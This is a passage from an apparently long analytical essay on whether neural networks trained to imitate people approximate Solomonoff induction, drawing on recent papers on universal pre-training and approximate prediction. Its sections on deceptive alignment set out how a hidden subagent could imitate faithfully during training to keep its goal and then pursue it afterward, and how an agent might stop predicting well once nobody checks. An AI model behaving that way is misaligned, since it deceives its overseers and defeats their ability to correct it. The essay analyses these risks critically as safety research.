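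Other researchers have changed the reward or the measure of divergence. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* trains the reward model to give low scores where it might be wrong. Policies trained on that reward did better without a KL penalty than with one. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) compares KL with the chi-squared divergence, which depends on the ratios between probabilities instead of their logarithms. Under a chi-squared limit of C, an event with base probability q can rise to at most about q + √(Cq). If the switching copies had a weight of 2^(−200) and C were 100, the chance of following them would stay below 10^(−29). But the same limit would block many harmless improvements. Raising the probability of a hundred separate good choices from one half to 1 gives a KL divergence of 69 nats, but a chi-squared divergence of about 10^30.

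## How much of this applies to trained neural networks?

A neural network trained to predict human text is the closest thing anyone has built to a universal imitator. It is a long calculation controlled by millions or billions of numbers called parameters, which start out random. During training, a computer shows the network a passage, checks how much probability it gave to each symbol that came next, and slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have raised that probability. This procedure, called gradient descent, doesn't list hypotheses, measure program length or explicitly apply Bayes' rule, so the theorems about the ideal predictor don't automatically hold for a network.

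### What separates a network from the ideal

The ideal predictor runs every program, however slow, while a network does a limited amount of calculation before predicting each symbol. This limit greatly weakens Christiano's argument about beings in other universes, since no network can simulate billions of years of history before predicting the next word. But it strengthens Yudkowsky's argument that a predictor needs goals to decide what to compute, because that argument applies only to machines with limited computing power.

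The ideal predictor also starts with every hypothesis on its list, including all the late-diverging ones, and removes each only when the data refute it. Gradient descent keeps one set of parameters and reaches only the settings that many small adjustments lead to. The network therefore isn't guaranteed to contain a malign computation, which weakens the case for takeover, but it isn't guaranteed to contain the true model of the person either. The querying imitator relies on the true model's predictions differing from those of the malign models, and a single network may contain nothing that makes those differing predictions.

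A network's preference among explanations comes from its design, its random starting point and the path that training takes. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that networks favour simple functions even before training, in a way compatible with Kolmogorov complexity. This rough match can't settle disputes in which 20 bits change the odds by a factor of about a million, so the differences between networks and Solomonoff induction could help either side.

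Finally, a network learns from a finite amount of data. Li and Teng compare the average squared error of a network trained on m independent sequences with that of the ideal mixture. The expected excess consists of a part due to the network's limited capacity, a part due to imperfect training, and a part that shrinks exponentially as m grows. However, the expected KL divergence between the ideal mixture and the network can be infinite for every m, because the network may give zero probability to something that never came up in training. An imitator could therefore give zero probability to a refusal that the accountant would make only in an emergency. Finite data make errors at rare moments more likely, but give no reason to think the errors would serve a goal.

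### Training a network to be a universal predictor

In theory, training can still lead a network to Solomonoff induction. Suppose that for each training sequence, a computer draws a program at random, with short programs more likely, and shows the network only the program's output. The Bayesian mixture that weights each program by how often training draws it makes the forecasts with the lowest average surprise. A network that learned to make these forecasts would revise them as it read a sequence, without changing its parameters, an ability researchers call in-context learning.

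For a network trained on human text, the prior weights in this argument are based on the frequencies of different kinds of author, not on program length. If the network learned these frequencies exactly, it would give weight only to the kinds of author who wrote its training text, and so presumably none to civilizations in other universes. This seems to me a stronger reason than slow computation to doubt that Christiano's argument applies to language models, although a real network learns the frequencies only approximately.

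Grau-Moya and colleagues tried the random-program method on five kinds of network, each in three sizes. Their programming language had seven instructions, and each program ran for at most 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and printed up to 256 symbols. Larger networks generally predicted the outputs better, and the outputs of longer programs were harder to predict. A thousand steps is far too few for intelligent life to evolve in a simulated universe, so the mixture these networks were learning contained none of Christiano's beings.

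Nobody can compute Solomonoff's own forecasts, so Grau-Moya and colleagues also trained networks on sequences for which a computer can calculate the exact Bayesian mixture. In these sequences, the next symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones. On 6,000 test sequences, the largest transformer matched the exact mixture. But the transformers failed when the sequences were 1,024 symbols long, four times the length used in training. An older design called an LSTM, which reads one symbol at a time and carries a running memory, did better. A transformer trained to imitate the accountant might similarly match the accountant on histories up to the length used in training and go wrong on longer ones. The team says it cannot guarantee that its networks share the universality of Solomonoff induction.

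In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) replaced the random programs with random neural networks. Bloem fed random characters through an LSTM with random parameters, which turned them into partly predictable text, and recycled some of the output through further random LSTMs. Bloem then trained transformers on about 20 million of these sequences, each 512 characters long, and tested them on data they had not been trained on. They predicted Wikipedia, a German book and computer code better than a simple statistical model that guesses each character from up to five preceding ones. Larger transformers also predicted real data better than smaller ones.

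On most of the artificial tests, however, the simple model did at least as well. One task the transformers failed was predicting a string of six random bits followed by the same bits reversed. Bloem notes that a truly universal predictor would have no trouble with it. Pre-training did help later learning. When Bloem trained a pre-trained network on Wikipedia or the Linux source code, its accuracy levelled off about a million examples sooner than that of a network starting from random parameters, and at a similar level.

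In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) adapted the choice of programs to the learner. They started with two transformers with random parameters, a generator that wrote programs and a learner that predicted the programs' outputs. The generator was rewarded when an output would push the learner's parameters in line with the learner's recent progress. Rewarding difficulty alone would have favoured random noise, which is hard to predict but gives the learner nothing to learn.

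The learner never trained on natural data, although the team used samples of web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate. Its predictions of text, images, speech and music still improved with computing power, following a power law. It also learned new tasks from examples. When given addition problems, it first predicted the most common symbols and then, after a few examples, copied earlier symbols. It began to predict the lower four binary digits correctly after about four examples, and the upper four by the eighth.

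Cowsik and colleagues compared this with a learner trained on programs drawn from a fixed prior that favours short ones, as Solomonoff's does. That learner improved much more slowly and showed little in-context learning. None of the 164 million programs drawn from the fixed prior printed a Fibonacci or geometric sequence, while the trained generator had found both within 512 rounds. All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters, so the result may not hold for large ones. If it does, engineers who want a useful general predictor will have a reason to move away from weighting programs by length, and the bit counts in the dispute over malign hypotheses will describe their systems less and less accurately.

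*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that good prediction is compatible with Solomonoff-like induction but not diagnostic of it, because any sufficiently general predictor will exploit statistical patterns. This objection applies to much of Bloem's evidence, since natural text contains many such patterns. It has less force against a learner that works out addition from eight examples, though learning to add is still far from weighing every computable hypothesis.

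### Good on average, bad in rare cases

As Li and Teng showed, even a network very close to the ideal mixture can predict one particular person badly. They also show that developers can protect a group of sources by giving it a larger share, λ, of the training data. If the network's forecasts cost η extra bits in total compared with the mixture for the new training data, its average excess error on that group is at most a constant times

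log₂(1/λ) + η/λ.

The comparison is with an ideal predictor specialized in that group. If η is 0.001 bits and records of accountants handling fraud make up a millionth of the training data, the expression comes to about 1,020. If the developers raise the share to 1%, it falls to about 6.7. Raising the share helps only with dangers that the developers can foresee and can find or invent examples of.

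*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) extends the analysis to a machine that uses a learned predictor to forecast the results of its actions. Training error can grow both because a situation is rare in the data and because people rarely took the machine's chosen action during data collection, and the two effects can multiply. If a situation makes up a millionth of the training data, and the machine takes an action 1,000 times as often as the people did, a small training error can grow by a factor of up to a billion. The two effects multiply in full only when the history has already revealed which rare situation the machine is in. A planner is especially vulnerable to these errors because it seeks out actions with good forecast results, including those that look good only because the forecast is wrong.

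A faithful imitator has some protection here, because the second factor is 1 if it takes each action exactly as often as the people did. But this protection disappears if the imitator starts to act differently from them, and it does not help in rare situations. Suwandi also points out that a low error on training data, or on unrelated text, does not establish that a network is as close to the ideal mixture as these theorems require.

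### A subagent that waits for training to end

None of these errors would have to serve a goal. The best-known argument for deceptive alignment, in which a network acquires a goal and hides it during training, comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which Evan Hubinger and four colleagues published in 2019. Cohen and Hutter restate the argument for a network trained only to imitate:

1. One way for a network to predict the accountant is to compute what the accountant would do and output the result.
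2. Another way is to contain a subagent that has its own goal and controls the output.
3. The subagent believes that it runs on a computer on Earth, that its outputs during training affect how its parameters change, and that its outputs after training will affect the world.
4. During training, it produces an accurate imitation so that gradient descent will leave its parameters, and therefore its goal, unchanged.
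5. After training, it pursues its goal.

Both networks fit the recorded actions equally well, so the second resembles a late-diverging hypothesis. Hubinger and colleagues claimed only that training might produce such a network. Their examples were agents trained for reward, and Cohen and Hutter object that examples of one kind of algorithm are poor evidence about another. Hubinger has said the original argument applies to any kind of machine learning.

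Cohen and Hutter's first reply concerns the beliefs in step 3. Training selects a subagent only for its contribution to the current prediction. What happens after the network has made that prediction and gradient descent has adjusted the parameters need not matter to the subagent. The narrow model, in which its choices matter only inside the current calculation, again explains everything it has experienced. To protect its future self, the subagent would also need a view about which part of the world counts as itself. Physics does not determine which part that is, and a planner can work well without such a view.

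This reply is convincing for a network that learns from a fixed set of recordings, because its outputs during training never change what it sees next. The reply is weaker if the network keeps training while in use, since the letters it sends will then affect the letters it receives.

Even with fixed recordings, the reply shows only that training doesn't favour the dangerous beliefs, not that it removes them. A network that predicts what people write about AI has to represent how AI training works, so the facts in step 3 are available to it. It also has to represent human plans that last for years. If the subagent reused that ability to plan, a long horizon might need no extra parameters, while a horizon that ended at the next update might need some. It isn't known which of the two a network would tend to learn.

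The second reply is that training would gradually remove the subagent. A component of the deceptive network has to compute what the accountant would do. During training, the subagent does nothing but approve that component's output, and Cohen and Hutter remark that "a rock could do that." The network would predict better if training repurposed the subagent's parameters for something useful, such as spotting exceptions. The subagent can't prevent this, because its only safe choice is to approve, and that gives it no way to cancel the adjustments to a huge number of separate parameters.

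The weak point is the assumption that the subagent does nothing useful. A planner that chose which details of a letter to focus on would improve the predictions, so training would preserve it. The planner would probably care about accuracy at first, and anyone arguing that it would become deceptive would still have to explain how it came to care about events after training.

A subagent that did nothing useful might also disappear slowly. Suppose the network calculates the strength of approval, z, and passes the accountant's predicted action through with weight 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). When z is 10, the weight is 99.995%, and a small change in z affects the weight about 5,500 times less than when z is 0. Gradient descent adjusts parameters in proportion to their effect on the prediction, so it would barely change the ones that set z. But many training methods shrink every parameter slightly at each update,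 which would help remove the subagent. If each update shrank unused parameters by one part in 100,000, half a million updates would reduce them to less than 1% of their original size.

Cohen and Hutter concede that their reply is "not a knockdown argument", because it depends on the design of the network. In some designs, the same parameters serve several purposes, so the subagent could share them with the component that imitates. Cohen and Hutter expect the sharing to break down, just as a network trained to recognize both pictures and music would gradually lose its ability to recognize music if all further training used pictures. This is plausible for an ability that needs many parameters of its own. But training maintains the planning ability that the network uses to predict people. A deceptive subagent could rely on that ability and add only a goal and a condition for acting on it.

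Something would still have to produce those additions, and gradient descent mostly builds what improves the predictions, along with any side effects. The argument therefore describes something that could happen to a pure imitator but gives little reason to expect it. An agent with its own goals is more likely to develop from a planner that improves the predictions.

### Would a network prefer agents with simple goals?

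Christiano gives a different reason for expecting such planners. He argues that a universal prior is a poor guide to the world, and that an intelligent agent could find a better prior by thinking about which explanations make sense. If such an agent is simple enough to describe, the best explanation of the data may be a program that contains the agent and uses its forecasts. He thinks the same could happen in a neural network, because the network's bias toward some explanations over others is also a poor guide.

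Christiano thinks this may affect unsafe systems less than safe ones, even though both would use neural networks. An agent that wants a larger bank balance only has to predict balances, and records can correct its mistakes. A machine meant to act in ways the accountant would endorse after reflection has to answer questions for which there are few or no records, so it depends more heavily on the network's poor preferences.

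This problem is less serious for a pure imitator, which only has to predict what the accountant does next. But Christiano's other worry applies to it directly. Agents with many different goals would all have a reason to predict well during training, and the simplest of them might have a goal unrelated to the accountant. That agent might stop predicting well once nobody could check its predictions.

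The experiments of Cowsik and colleagues support one part of this argument, since a learned choice of programs was far more useful than a fixed preference for short ones. But the designers built the generator as a separate network and rewarded it, so the experiments don't show that a network trained only to predict would develop such an agent internally. More data should also reduce the advantage of a better prior, because any two universal priors eventually lead to the same conclusions. The evidence that networks tend to learn simple functions doesn't settle whether such an agent would develop, because it concerns the overall relationship between a network's inputs and outputs. A network with very simple behaviour could contain an agent with a complicated goal, or no agent at all.

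Christiano is unsure how serious the problem is in practice, though he sees a reasonable chance that it will matter. His preferred solution is to give the main system a prior so good that no agent inside the system could gain an advantage by finding a better one.

### What present systems can show

Studying the leading language models can't settle these questions, because their developers train them for reward after they have learned to predict text. If one of them deceives a user or gets around a restriction, the reward training may be the cause. The Mixtral experiment has the same limitation, since the silent teachers were also trained for reward.

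The networks that Grau-Moya, Bloem, Cowsik and their colleagues tested are closer to the right kind of system, because they learned only to predict. But they were small and learned from artificial data, and the tests measured their accuracy without having any of them act in a person's place.

A direct test would be to take a capable network before any reward training, let it act for a long time in the situations its demonstrators faced, and record how its behaviour differed from theirs, especially whether the differences pushed events in a consistent direction. The training text would need care because today's web includes the output of reward-trained models, and a network that predicted such text perfectly would sometimes imitate those models instead of people.

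*The AIXI Perspective on AI Safety* (Wyeth, 2026) considers what the idealized theory can offer people who build such systems. AIXI is an imaginary agent that uses Solomonoff induction to predict the results of its actions and chooses those with the highest expected reward. Wyeth thinks the theory assumes roughly the right amount of access to a machine's workings, though he warns that a career in the field may bias him in its favour. The theory assumes that people can read the predictor's probabilities but not its reasoning, which is a good description of a network trained only to predict. Reward training produces a policy whose plans people can't read, so the theory may assume more access to those systems than anyone has.

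Wyeth wants researchers to have safe designs ready for abilities that engineers might plausibly gain. One is the ability to make a system act cautiously in ambiguous situations, perhaps by combining several networks and detecting inputs unlike the training data. Another is the ability to make a system optimize only for near-term outcomes, perhaps by training it only on short-term feedback. He hopes to build practical versions of such ideas soon.

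One reader objected that AIXI leaves out the inner alignment problem, because the theory gives the agent its goal. Wyeth replied that a malign hypothesis with too much weight could give AIXI a false belief about what earns reward, and that the resulting behaviour might look much like the pursuit of a wrong goal. Discussing systems trained for reward, he also asked why a change of date should alter a network's goal but leave its abilities intact, if the network generalizes well. This is a good question about a network that has learned an arbitrary switch, but it doesn't answer the argument about deceptive alignment, in which the subagent keeps the same goal and changes its behaviour because its circumstances have changed.

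In the same exchange, Wyeth said that results about AIXI will hold for real systems only in the long run, if at all, so he expects to transfer only guarantees that still hold after changes by a constant factor. The outcome of the dispute over malign hypotheses depends on constant factors, so it doesn't meet this standard. Solomonoff's limit on total error meets it more easily, since dividing the true model's prior weight by a constant only adds a fixed number of bits to the limit. The problem of late-diverging behaviour doesn't depend on the constants, because if two networks behave identically on every test, the tests can't show which of them will behave differently later.
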